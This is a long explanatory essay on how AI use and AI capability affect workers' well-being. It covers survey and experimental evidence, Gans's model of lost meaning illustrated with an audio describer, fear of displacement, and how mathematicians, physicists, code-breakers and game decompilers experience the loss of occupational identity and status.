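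The other survey, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being*, covered 360 employees in three rounds and found that AI use was associated with better feelings about work. The article argues that people gain when they work directly with the AI, take part in decisions and remain accountable for the outcome. The two surveys may therefore have reached people who use AI in different ways, though neither can confirm this.

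### What larger surveys find

The first large study, *Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-Being* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2023), followed about 16,000 Germans through surveys from 2000 to 2020. It rated each occupation's exposure to AI by how often its workers used digital systems such as speech recognition or automatic text processing. It then compared workers in more and less exposed occupations before and after 2015, when German firms began to adopt AI in larger numbers. Each person kept the rating of the first occupation the survey recorded for them, so a worker who left an exposed job because of AI still counted as exposed.

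After 2015, life satisfaction among workers exposed to AI fell by about 0.04 standard deviations relative to other workers, about 13% of the effect of being unemployed. They also became less satisfied with their jobs and more worried about losing them. Their mental health didn't change noticeably. The study included only people who had started work before 2000, so its results apply to middle-aged and older workers.

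The published article, *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025), covers the same years but finds no sizeable harm to well-being or mental health. If anything, exposed workers' health improved, perhaps because their jobs became less physically demanding. Nikolova and colleagues note that the article still links working directly with AI to slightly lower well-being. The result evidently depends on how exposure is measured, so the negative finding in the 2023 version deserves little weight. The data in both versions also end two years before ChatGPT appeared, and the AI they cover was mostly not used for writing.

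*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) uses a 2023 national survey that asked 5,742 Finnish employees directly whether they worked with AI. About 9% said they did, 19% said only others at their workplace did, and 71% said nobody there did.

People who worked with AI were 0.13 points more satisfied with their jobs, on a five-point scale, than people in workplaces without it. After Bryson and colleagues adjusted for occupation, education, health, industry and other differences, the gap shrank to 0.05 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the original gap therefore arose because AI users tended to have better jobs. The estimate is imprecise, but a large drop in satisfaction is unlikely, because the margin of error runs from about 0.04 standard deviations below other workers to 0.17 above. The main doubt is that contented workers may have been quicker to take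 up AI, which could hide some harm.

The survey measured work engagement by asking whether people felt enthusiastic, energetic and happily absorbed in their work. AI users scored 12% of a standard deviation higher than non-users, and the difference was 36% for the 99 people who fully agreed that AI was essential to their work. This could mean that intensive use makes work more absorbing, or that people who are already enthusiastic about their work find more uses for AI.

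In the survey, 7.9% of people in 2018 and 7.8% in 2023 feared that technology would soon replace their work. Those who had this fear in 2018 were generally no more likely than others to change occupation or lose their job over the next five years. People with this fear were less satisfied with their jobs, whether or not they used AI.

Studies elsewhere found equally small differences, not all in the same direction. In *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, a 2026 survey of employed Americans, people who used AI for more kinds of task were slightly more satisfied with life, by about 0.1 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the number of kinds. In *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, workers with more exposure to AI reported slightly lower life satisfaction and financial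 security. That study counted automated tracking and software that allocates work as exposure. A chatbot that helps someone write a report probably affects her differently from software that times her breaks.

Industrial robots are the closest precedent. Nikolova and colleagues cite evidence that earlier automation made work feel more routine to the people who still did it. Workers who stayed did what the machines required, with less say over the order and pace of their tasks. Giuntella and colleagues cite studies that found that robots harmed mental health in the United States but found no such harm in Germany, where unions and employment protection are stronger. Bryson and colleagues suggest that Finland's safety net may also have softened the effects of AI. If so, the reassuring results from Germany and Finland may not apply to American workers, although the American survey from 2026 shows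 no sign of harm so far.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology has disowned a widely quoted 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, who was a student there. The paper reported that AI made materials scientists less satisfied with their work, and it therefore should not be treated as evidence.

### Why experiments find larger effects than surveys

The simplest reason is that most people use AI for only a small part of the week. Suppose that working alone straight after using AI lowers motivation by 0.5 standard deviations for an hour. Someone who uses AI for two hours in a 40-hour week might have two such hours, which would lower her average motivation for the week by 0.025 standard deviations. The Finnish survey could reliably detect only differences of about 0.15 or more between AI users and other workers, so it would almost certainly miss an effect of that size even if it were real.

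Experiments also test extreme cases. Lee and colleagues told people to paste in a text without changing it, but an employee who is free to choose may copy routine emails and write the difficult ones herself. She may also feel no loss from copying text she never thought of as hers. Zhang and Amos asked about creative work in which AI does the most creative part, where people have the most to lose.

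Another difference is that the experiments measure how people feel about a text they have just written, while the surveys measure job satisfaction, which also depends on people's bosses, pay and commutes. In Nikolova and colleagues' experiment, slogans labelled as AI-made lowered the meaning people found in one short task by only 0.07 standard deviations. An effect that small would be hard to see in a rating of a whole job.

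The effects could shrink further as workers get used to AI, just like the effect on satisfaction that Noy and Zhang measured. But workers could also end up worse off, because the pleasure of an easy task is likely to fade as AI becomes normal, while a loss of confidence may grow if someone goes months without practising the skill. A half-hour experiment is too short to show either change.

The surveys are less reassuring than they look because their data are old. The Finnish survey was done in 2023, when fewer than 2% of employees fully agreed that AI was essential to their work. By 2026 some employees were supervising agents that did more hours of work than they did, and a survey of people who occasionally used a chatbot or translation software is weak evidence about them. Heavy users in Finland were more engaged than other workers, while those in Wang and Li's Chinese sample felt less effective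 a month later. Both could be true of the same person, who might be absorbed in running a team of agents but increasingly unsure that she could do the work herself.

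## What changes when a machine could do the job but the worker stays

A worker can lose something to AI without ever using it. Rosa, for example, writes audio descriptions, the spoken narration that lets blind people follow a film. She learns that an AI system now writes them as well as she does. Her employer doesn't buy it, and her pay, hours and tasks stay the same. But she may find the work less satisfying now that she knows blind viewers could get a good description without her.

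In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans (2026) models how this feeling could affect wages, automation and the profits of companies that build such machines. The paper is theoretical, so its conclusions depend on whether people really feel this way.

### Two sources of meaning

Besides pay, workers in Gans's model value producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. For Rosa, producing something useful means that blind viewers can follow the film. A machine that could do her task wouldn't make her descriptions less useful, but it would reduce the difference her own performance makes, even if nobody used the machine.

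The July version of the paper, according to the blog essay SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), measures the difference a worker makes against a "perceived fallback", the value she believes would exist without her. A simple formula for the idea, which is an illustration and not Gans's own equation, is

value of making a difference = a × (value of the output − perceived fallback)

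where a is how much each unit of difference is worth to the worker. Suppose a year of Rosa's descriptions is worth 100 points to viewers, and without her they would get hurried ones from an untrained colleague, worth 40. She makes a difference of 60 points. If each point is worth €250 to her, that comes to €15,000 a year. Then the machine arrives. Its descriptions are also worth 100, but Rosa doubts that anyone would use it for every film, so she puts the fallback at 80. Her difference shrinks to 20 points, worth €5,000.

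The fallback is a belief, so it can be wrong in either direction. Rosa would lose nothing if she never heard of the machine. If a polished demonstration convinced her that a machine worked when it failed on most films, she would lose as much as if it did work.

### How a machine that can't compete takes the job

Suppose Rosa's next best option is worth €50,000 a year to her, counting pay and everything else. As long as making a difference is worth €15,000 a year to her, she will describe films for a wage of €35,000. A machine with the same output costs €40,000 a year, which is too expensive to compete with her. The example leaves out her satisfaction at producing something useful, because the machine doesn't change it.

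| Hypothetical example, per year | Before the machine exists | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total value Rosa needs | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Value of making a difference | €15,000 | €5,000 |
| Wage she needs | €35,000 | €45,000 |
| Cost of the machine | | €40,000 |

Once the machine exists, Rosa needs €45,000 to stay, which makes the machine €5,000 cheaper than keeping her. The original job was still €5,000 better than the machine, because it produced the same descriptions for €35,000 and left Rosa equally well off.

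Her employer isn't making a mistake by switching, since the €35,000 arrangement is no longer on offer. The loss happened when somebody invented the machine. Rosa loses nothing in this version, because she moves to an option also worth €50,000 to her. The employer bears the €5,000 or passes it on to its customers. SmarterArticles compares this with "so-so automation", the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's term for technology that replaces people without raising output much.

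The result depends on the machine's cost. At €30,000, the machine would have replaced Rosa anyway, and everyone together would have been €5,000 better off. At €48,000, she would keep the job, and her employer would pay her €10,000 more for the same work. The loss of meaning causes her replacement only if the machine costs between €35,000 and €45,000. This range is narrower for workers who cared less about making a difference.

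The example also assumes that her next best option keeps its value. If that option is subtitling, which AI can do too, its value may drop to €44,000. Rosa would then describe films for €39,000, just below the cost of the machine. She would keep her job and be €6,000 a year worse off. When AI can do many kinds of work at once, workers like her may therefore be more likely to keep their jobs at lower pay.

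The model also leaves out the benefit of the machine doing work that nobody does now. Many films have no audio description at all, and if the machine could describe ten for the price of one, the gain to viewers might easily outweigh Rosa's loss.

### When pay doesn't change

Most employers don't recalculate wages when a new machine appears. Suppose Rosa's employer agreed years ago to pay her €45,000. She values making a difference at €15,000, so the job is worth €60,000 to her, and she starts with a rent of €10,000. Her employer never buys the machine because its biggest client insists on human writers.

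When the value of making a difference falls to €5,000, the job is worth €50,000 to her, the same as her next best option. She stays, and her employer has no reason to offer a raise, so she bears the whole loss and her rent falls to zero. In the four-term account, the non-monetary value of work is −€10,000 and the other three terms are zero. The loss does not appear in payroll records or employment statistics.

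Her loss can't exceed her rent, because beyond that point she would leave. If the value of making a difference fell to €2,000, the job would be worth €47,000 to her, and the employer would have to add €3,000 to keep her. A worker with no rent would leave unless she got a raise. So the people with the most to lose are those whose jobs are much better than their alternatives, such as long-serving staff at a firm that pays well.

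It is hard to tell which case is more common. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay hardly moved in the US payroll data, which fits the fixed-pay case. But we would also expect this if most workers felt no loss of meaning and so didn't need compensating.

### Why a developer can profit from the loss

Now suppose a software company develops the machine and sells access to it. The machine costs the company €40,000 a year, and the company can charge any fee below the wage the employer would otherwise pay. If the invention had not changed Rosa's feelings, that wage would be €35,000 and the company would make no sale. Because the invention has raised the wage she needs to €45,000, the company can charge almost that much and earn nearly €5,000 a year.

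Her employer now pays about €10,000 more for the same descriptions. Half of this is the developer's profit, and the other half pays for a more expensive way of doing the work. The invention makes money for the developer but leaves people as a whole €5,000 worse off. Gans writes that the developer's return "includes the meaning the invention removes".

This also affects which machines get built. Ulrich processes invoices at Rosa's company for €43,000 and doesn't care whether he or somebody else does it. A machine for invoices would also cost €40,000. Automating his work would save €3,000 a year, while automating Rosa's would waste €5,000. But the developer could earn up to €3,000 from Ulrich's employer for the invoice machine and up to €5,000 for the description machine, so the developer would wrongly choose to automate the more meaningful, lower-paid task.

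An employer deciding whether to build the machine for its own use would behave better, as long as wages respond. Because the machine would raise Rosa's wage from €35,000 to €45,000, the employer would count that increase as a cost and not build it. If her pay is fixed at €45,000, however, building the machine saves the employer €5,000, while Rosa loses her €10,000 rent.

In both cases the inventor ignores the effect on companies that never adopt the machine. Suppose twenty people write audio descriptions at such companies, and each loses €10,000 a year of the value they get from making a difference. The workers bear the total loss of €200,000 a year if their pay is fixed, and their employers bear it if it isn't. If ten other companies buy the system, the developer earns at most €50,000 and bears none of that loss. Economists call a cost to people outside a transaction an externality.

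In the July version of the paper, Gans put more emphasis on publicity. He argued that better technical quality improves what a machine produces, while greater public prominence only lowers the value of human work, so a developer could gain by staging a demonstration before licensing anything. The abstract of the latest version doesn't mention demonstrations and attributes the loss of value to the machine's capability itself.

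That change avoids an awkward feature of the earlier argument. SmarterArticles reports that Gans counts all the meaning people experience as part of their welfare, even when it rests on a false belief. Imagine a proofreader who is proud of catching errors that nobody else would notice, unaware that a spellchecker has been catching them for years. Telling him would lower his welfare in the model, but few people would consider that the same kind of harm as Rosa's, because her belief that viewers depended on her was correct until the machine arrived.

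### Testing the premise with slogans

A machine that could do the job may not make work feel less meaningful. Most workers could always have been replaced by another person, yet many find their jobs meaningful. SmarterArticles cites a survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in which a third of workers were intrinsically motivated by their jobs. The other two thirds may have little of this kind of meaning to lose.

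Nikolova and colleagues ran the closest experiment, in nationally representative surveys of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people in early 2025. They told participants that many people don't drink enough water and asked them to help choose a slogan for a health campaign. Participants first rated how meaningful this task seemed, averaging 4.87 out of 7 in the United States and 5.09 in the Netherlands.

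Everyone then judged the same three slogans. A random half read that a marketing professional had written them, and the other half read that AI-powered marketing software had. Afterwards, participants again rated how meaningful the task was and could suggest a slogan. The three researchers read every suggestion and counted it as effort if at least two of them agreed that it was a real slogan.

The AI label made the task slightly less meaningful to participants, by 0.07 standard deviations. It also made them 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan. Since 26% of all participants offered one, that implies rates of about 28% with the human label and 24% with the AI label. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, a summary by the same researchers, describes the effects as similar in the two countries, but the paper itself attributes the drop in effort mainly to the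 Dutch sample.

An earlier experiment by Abel and Johnson (2025), which Nikolova and colleagues describe, suggests the opposite. 654 Americans read the same short story, labelled as written by either a human or ChatGPT. Those who went on to the next stage copied out text for one minute, and people who had seen the AI label copied about 19% more words. But copying text is routine, while writing a slogan takes an idea, and someone who thinks a machine has already produced the ideas may see no point in adding one.

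The slogan experiment supports Gans's premise only indirectly. The participants judged slogans for a few minutes and had no career or skill at stake. Software had already written the slogans, whereas Rosa's employer never uses the machine. The software had also taken over the step before the participants' judging, while in Gans's model a machine could do the worker's own task, so the effect might well be larger for a professional slogan writer.

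Participants also rated the slogans as less creative and less persuasive when they thought software had written them. Choosing among three weak slogans is less worthwhile than choosing among three good ones, which could explain part of the fall in meaning. In Gans's model, by contrast, the machine's output is as good as the worker's.

The experiment had no wages either, so it can't show whether people would demand more pay. Researchers could test this directly by asking working translators or illustrators for the lowest pay they would accept, before and after truthfully telling them that a system could match their work, while changing nothing else about their jobs.

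SmarterArticles reports a 2024 study of factory robots and workers in twenty European countries by Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev. The number of robots grew by an average of 389% between 2005 and 2020, and this growth was associated with a 3.5% fall in how meaningful the average worker found the job. Those robots were in use and had changed people's daily work, so the study can't isolate the effect of simply having a machine that could do the job.

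### Fear of being replaced

Losing the sense of making a difference is separate from fearing the loss of the job. If Rosa had a lifetime guarantee of employment, she would not fear losing her job, but in Gans's model the machine would still cost her €10,000 a year. A colleague who doesn't care who writes the descriptions would lose no meaning but might still worry about losing his job.

Finding a job less meaningful and fearing its loss could push people in opposite directions. Workers whose jobs have lost their meaning have less reason to stay, while those who fear losing a job that still means a great deal to them have more reason to hold on to it and may work longer hours to look indispensable.

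A study published in *Frontiers in Public Health* in November 2026 found a pattern like the second. According to *Трудоголизм связали с угрозой автоматизации* (2026), a report in the Russian business newspaper Коммерсантъ, the researchers surveyed 337 information and communication technology workers in China. The workers rated how much they worried that new technology would replace staff, how meaningful they found their work and how prone they were to overwork. A month later, they answered questions about burnout.

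Workers who worried more about being displaced were more likely to overwork, and the link was stronger among those who found their work more meaningful. People who overworked also reported more burnout a month later. The researchers measured burnout only in the second survey, so it's unclear whether it rose during that month. Some workers may have been burned out from the start, and exhausted people may see threats more readily. SmarterArticles writes that fear of displacement drives burnout, but this study design can't establish that.

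Yamada (2026) tried to account for the fact that unhappy workers may be more fearful to begin with. The analysis uses only the part of workers' fear that can be predicted from two published ratings of how exposed each occupation is to AI or automation. A gloomy temperament shouldn't affect an occupation's rating, although gloomy people might choose some occupations over others.

By this method, fear of AI made people less engaged with their work, more inclined to quit and less likely to find the work meaningful. Fear made middle-aged workers hold on to their jobs instead. They may have the most to lose by leaving, since many have built up seniority that a new employer wouldn't pay for. The harm to mental health was concentrated among younger and self-employed people. These findings assume that an occupation's exposure to AI affects people only by frightening them. If exposed workers also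 use AI more, or their tasks have already changed, some of the apparent effect of fear comes from those differences.

Fear may also change how people treat their employer and colleagues. *担心被AI取代，员工会出现“道德脱钩”？* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports a survey of workers in 18 industries by the psychologist Tahira Probst of Washington State University Vancouver and European colleagues. The researchers asked about fear that a whole occupation would disappear, which Probst distinguishes from fear of losing a particular job.

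People who feared for their occupation were more likely to find excuses for behaviour they would normally consider wrong, which psychologists call moral disengagement. They also admitted to more lateness and idle browsing at work. The link was clear in highly exposed industries such as finance and insurance, and weak in forestry and construction. The survey relied on workers' reports of their own behaviour. It also can't show that the fear came first, because people who already cut corners might be more pessimistic about their occupation.

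Reviews of the wider research find the same links and the same weakness, which is that most of the studies observed people without random assignment. *Impact of artificial intelligence and work digitalization on mental health* finds that awareness of AI's potential to replace people is consistently associated with more stress and lower well-being, often through job insecurity and workload. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* finds that AI is rarely linked to burnout by a single route. One study it covers linked AI to job insecurity, and job insecurity to work interfering with family life. Another linked stress from using AI to exhaustion, and found that people who felt capable with AI were less exhausted.

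*Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* argues that employees who think AI could replace their occupation come to see their work as less important and less unique, and so as less meaningful. This is one reason why fear and loss of meaning might go together after all. The argument is close to Gans's premise, except that the loss starts from what it means to belong to the occupation.

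Fear can also be a poor guide to who will lose a job, as the Finnish survey found. Gallup, the US polling company, reports that frequent AI use makes workers less certain about their job security when their employer gives no clear guidance, and that workers are more likely to feel insecure when AI's role is ambiguous. An employer with no plans to automate could therefore spare its staff some worry by telling them so. That would not help with Rosa's other loss, because the machine exists whatever her employer intends.

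## Status and occupational identity when a skill stops being scarce

Rosa, who writes audio descriptions of films, found her work less satisfying once a machine could do it, even though nobody treated her any differently. Other describers have asked her for advice, and when she meets strangers, she tells them about her work first. If anyone can now produce a decent description, she may in time lose some of her colleagues' respect and some of her sense of who she is.

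### How an occupation becomes part of a person

Occupational identity is the part of a person's sense of self that comes from their occupation or craft, and it takes years to form. A doctoral student in mathematics learns to spend months on one problem, keeps meeting the same people at conferences, and eventually notices that they have begun to treat her as a mathematician. She can't become one just by deciding that she is, because membership depends partly on recognition from existing members.

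In an Elon University survey of US adults for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), 64% of workers said paid work was extremely or very important to their personal identity, and 70% said the same about their sense of meaning and purpose. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 39% of employees said their job or career was that important to their overall identity. The wording of the questions probably explains most of the gap, since so large a change in three years is unlikely. Valuing paid work is also different from valuing a particular occupation. A claims handler who would be ashamed to be out of work may not mind changing occupation, while a translator who takes a compliance job may still miss being a translator.

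In *Economics and Identity* (2000), the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton added identity to the usual economic account of well-being, in which people care about what they consume and how hard they work. In their model, people sort themselves and others into social categories, and each category comes with an ideal and with rules about how its members should behave. Roughly,

well-being = value of consumption, leisure and so on + gain or loss of identity

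The identity term depends on the category's status, how closely the person fits its ideal, and whether she and others follow the rules.

Suppose describers believe that a good describer watches the film several times and finds every word herself. If Rosa's employer had her correct machine drafts instead, she would be breaking the rules of her craft, and she would lose identity even if no listener could tell the difference. She could also lose identity without changing anything she does. In one of Akerlof and Kranton's examples, a man feels like less of a man when a woman does what he considers a man's job. By the same reasoning, Rosa may feel like less of a describer when people with no training produce descriptions.

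The standards of a craft can change, however. Computer scientist Boaz Barak's essay *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026) describes how Italian mathematicians in the sixteenth century won jobs in equation-solving duels and kept their formulas secret. Proving theorems became the most prized activity only later. Mathematicians' ideals could therefore change again, though this would be less help to someone who has spent thirty years living up to the present one.

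### Why status is relative

Identity is who a person takes herself to be, and status is her standing in the eyes of others. Either can change without the other. A village potter may firmly see herself as a potter but have little standing outside the village, and people can become famous for work they feel no attachment to.

Status is relative, so it can't rise for everyone. Suppose Rosa is one of ten people who write audio descriptions in her city, and everyone agrees on how the ten rank. If she climbs from fourth place to second, two others each drop a place. AI can't lower everyone's rank within the group either, although describers as a group may lose status relative to sound engineers, who then gain it. Occupational identity isn't relative in this way, so all ten describers could lose some of it at once.

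In *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now*, the economist Shiller (2019) writes that people don't agree on who ranks where, and that each person "savors his or her own imaginary high ranking". He adds that the story people can tell about their job affects where they rank. A society with many crafts, clubs and local reputations may therefore let many people feel they are near the top of something.

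Status depends on the size of a worker's lead as well as on rank. In the earlier example of two support agents, AI shrank the veteran's lead over the beginner without removing it, so colleagues have less reason to admire the veteran for ranking first.

### When outsiders can do the work

*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, describes how Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The model broke the cipher in six hours. Church needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period, and felt "an unbelievable sense of satisfaction and excitement".

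Church then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to check the solution. Tomokiyo said that people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on the list since mid-September. He was excited to see old problems solved but had "mixed feelings" because AI seemed to have solved them so easily. Another code-breaker told him, "I feel useless."

For hobbyists like these, much of the satisfaction came from being first. Someone who spends a year deciphering a letter by hand can still enjoy the work, but loses the chance to be the first to read it in two centuries if a newcomer solves it in an evening. Historians still benefit, whoever deciphers the letters. Tomokiyo still has a role too, since Church went to an expert to check the answer.

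Something similar has happened to volunteers who decompile old video games, which means working back from the finished program to source code that people can read and change. They do it to run the games on new machines, to modify or preserve them, or for the challenge. A medium-sized game used to take a group of volunteers years. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that decomp.dev, a website that tracked these projects, announced in October that it was closing because AI had broken "the community aspect of decompilation".

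The site's administrator, known as Encounter, did not object to AI's results and wrote that AI could speed up the work significantly with guidance and code reviews from people. But outsiders were taking half-finished projects, completing them with AI and releasing the results separately, without contributing to the original. The site had shown each project's progress as a percentage, which was fun to watch when every fraction of a point took real effort but had since become "a hollow numbers game". *Video Game Decomp Hub Closes Due To AI* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that the site also blamed "drive-by contributions", and *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) says that some other decompilation communities have given up altogether.

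These volunteers worked for free, so in the four-term account their labour income did not change when others could do the work faster. They may gain as customers, because more old games now run on modern computers. Their loss is non-monetary and, at least in Encounter's telling, seems to have had less to do with rank than with the shared project. The administrator of one site can't speak for everyone who used it, and people who only wanted to play the games probably feel no loss.

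Nineteenth-century craftsmen also tried to keep outsiders from their trade. Framework knitters in the English Midlands made stockings on knitting frames, and in 1811 some began to smash certain employers' frames. They objected to employers who sold cheap stockings sewn from cut cloth and hired people without the customary seven-year apprenticeship. They had nothing against machines as such, since their trade had used the frame for more than two hundred years. In 1812 the knitters asked Parliament to regulate the trade, but the House of Lords rejected the bill. Two years later Parliament repealed the old law that had required apprenticeships in many trades.

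The knitters were defending both their wages and their standing, and it is hard to tell how much each mattered. Apprenticeship limited the number of competitors and also proved that a knitter had earned a place in the trade. The decompilation volunteers help separate the two motives, because they minded the outsiders even though no wages were at stake.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results that AI had found. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release on similar grounds, writing that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who reports this in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), calls the position untenable. He argues that mathematical problems are open to anyone who wants to solve them, and that nobody could enforce a ban once anyone with a subscription can try. He also sees no public benefit in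 leaving the problems alone. This seems right as far as it goes, but the mathematicians' loss can be real even if they have no right to prevent it.

### When experts no longer stand out

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis writes that mathematicians gain no status from definitions, lose status by explaining other people's work, and get the best jobs by proving the hardest theorems. Bessis quotes the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who thought explanation was work for "second-rate minds". Under this ranking, a machine that proves hard theorems takes away mathematicians' main way to stand out.

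The 372 results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Their nine-year-old son teased her that a robot had solved the problem she had worked on her whole career. Aaronson writes that she probably felt every emotion at once. She could feel vindicated, because many colleagues had doubted the conjecture and she never had. She found the paper nearly unreadable and its main construction "alien craziness", but she also saw a lot to learn from it and imagined a "heavenly" future for people with creative ideas that AI could help to check.

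Aaronson adds that everyone in these fields who cared about solving clearly stated problems is now "in the same boat". This should soften the loss of status, because Moshkovitz's rank among her colleagues may not have changed. It does less to soften the loss of identity, because if solving such problems was part of what it meant to be a theorist, all of them have lost that part.

Seven weeks later, three computer scientists published a fast method for finding the network of least total weight that connects a set of points. The problem had been open for decades, and Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson reports this result and an AI proof of another famous conjecture, and describes the drinking as "thirsty" rather than sad.

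An AI proof can also raise someone's standing. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, and in November 2026 AI proved it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson jokes that people should listen to him more because his prediction was right. People who pose a good question keep the credit for it when a machine finds the answer, at least if they posed it before machines could pose such questions too.

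Expertise also becomes harder to recognize. The mathematician Matt Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), writes that universities have long treated publication in a good journal as evidence of a good mathematician. Editors now seem to be agreeing to judge a paper by its mathematics, whatever part AI played. That is reasonable for a journal, but it leaves hiring committees without their usual evidence. Suppose ten people apply for a post and the department invites to interview the two who have papers in a leading journal. If AI helps eight of the ten to publish there, the department can no longer use the papers to decide whom to invite, and the original two lose their advantage even though they are as good as ever.

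The department will then look for other strengths. Baker expects good teaching and clear explanation to count for more, which would raise the standing of the people Hardy looked down on. When a profession changes what it admires, some members lose standing and others gain it, and those who gain are less likely to write essays about loss.

Career stage matters too. Baker calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career", and says that students and researchers without permanent posts are understandably frightened. Unlike a student, an established mathematician has theorems from before AI that nobody can attribute to a machine. Hampshire, an early-career mathematician, writes in *The Dark Night of Mathematics* that people can go on proving theorems for fun, but that nobody will pay them for it.

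Physicists describe a similar mixture. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) reports that Suvrat Raju collected 50 unpublished research calculations to test AI. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them and found errors in some of the human solutions. Raju slept badly for a couple of nights out of astonishment, excitement and fear. Andreas Karch, who had supplied one of the flawed solutions, now has the model check one of his old papers for mistakes each day and keeps AI agents running around the clock. Another physicist reported that an AI model took ten hours to recreate the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculation by hand.

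Some physicists define their craft by the questions they ask. At a debate reported by Physics World, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind called asking questions "the essence of being a good physicist" and said that it was, so far, entirely a human domain. Someone who accepts this can lose the calculations to AI and still feel like a physicist. But that identity depends on AI remaining unable to ask such questions, and Ginsberg was describing only what AI can do so far.

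### When people stop crediting the person

Sometimes AI gets the credit for work that people did. After OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, Baker wrote that the news felt like a loss instead of a triumph, partly because much of the coverage left out Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had contributed key ideas. The decompilation volunteers had a similar complaint on a smaller scale, since someone who uses AI to finish the last part of a project can release the whole thing as their own.

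In other cases AI did most of the work. The three computer scientists who published the network method wrote that AI had generated their main ideas and that they had checked, simplified and clarified them. Authors who disclose this get less prestige than the same result would have brought them a year earlier. Disclosure also protects colleagues who still work unaided, because readers can tell whose work relied on AI.

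Workers may also lose credit when others wrongly suspect them of using AI, though this is harder to measure and nobody has yet measured how often it happens. In the slogan experiment by Nikolova and colleagues, people rated the same slogans as less creative when they thought software had written them. Readers would presumably also mark down a human writer's work if they wrongly assumed the writer had used AI. Workers also have a reason to hide their AI use. Wolfe (2026), in *I run an organization dedicated to collective grieving*, cites a Microsoft survey in which 53% of workers feared that using AI for their most important work would make them seem easy to replace. If enough workers hide their use, a colleague who doesn't use AI can't easily prove it.

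### Chess, Go and work known to be human

Machines have beaten the best chess players since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, but people still play and watch chess. Barak describes the game as "actually thriving", and Baker expects mathematicians to carry on for the same reason that people still play chess. Chess professionals have kept their standing, which suggests that it doesn't depend only on the scarcity of their skill.

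Chess differs from most work, though. Spectators want to know which of two people will win, even though a computer could beat both. The rules bar computers from competing, so a grandmaster's rank among people is as clear as ever. An employer who needs a contract translated usually cares more about the translation than about who produced it. Chess also supports few professionals compared with the number of people who play it.

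A high rank among people may mean less to a worker once AI surpasses everyone. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, lost four of five games to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". AlphaGo had not changed his rank among people, but ranking first among them no longer meant being the best player. Most professionals carried on, and many now train with AI.

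Some people will always want work because a person made it. Baker quotes a colleague, Josephine Yu, who feels less awe and joy at AI-generated mathematics and compares it to a favourite band releasing an album of AI songs. Yu wouldn't buy the album but understands that many people would. Barak reports that another mathematician, Weinreich, has called on departments to reserve posts for people who avoid AI and to give AI-free papers more weight in promotions. Barak doubts that this can work for an academic field, because anyone who cares about applications will need the discoveries AI makes possible, and it isn't clear whether an AI-free paper could cite them.

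Buyers who prefer human work also have to be able to recognise it. Officials at a chess tournament can watch the players, but Encounter found it impossible to keep track of which decompilation projects people led and which ones AI did, even on a site devoted to human effort. Buyers can easily see that people are doing the work at a pottery class or a concert, but they can't see who made an illustration or a translation that arrives by email.

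*Why Is Everyone In Tech So Sad?* (Horwath, 2026) describes a commuter who spent half an hour on a call about profit margins, then took out his needles to finish a winter hat for a niece. He was visibly proud of it, although machines had taken over knitting as a trade long before he was born. His pride didn't depend on the skill being scarce, but he had to earn his living another way.

### New crafts around new tools

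The framework knitters' craft grew up around a machine, and similar crafts may now be forming around AI. Karch, for example, has to decide what his agents should work on, and Encounter's account of good decompilation includes guiding the model and reviewing its code. At Notre-Dame in Paris, historians trained an AI system to transcribe 14,600 pages of medieval records, a job that would have taken decades by hand. The project's leader, Julie Claustre, told AFP that it allows inquiries that nobody could have attempted before. The historians' skill has become more useful because they have more documents to interpret.

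A craft that depends on what AI can't yet do may be short-lived. In September 2025 Aaronson, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that AI had reached his own speciality in quantum computing. He said it could help an expert who was stuck, much as a colleague would, but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper, a situation he called a "sweet spot". Thirteen months later OpenAI released its 372 results. Someone who had built a new identity around directing the AI of 2025 would then have had to rebuild it.

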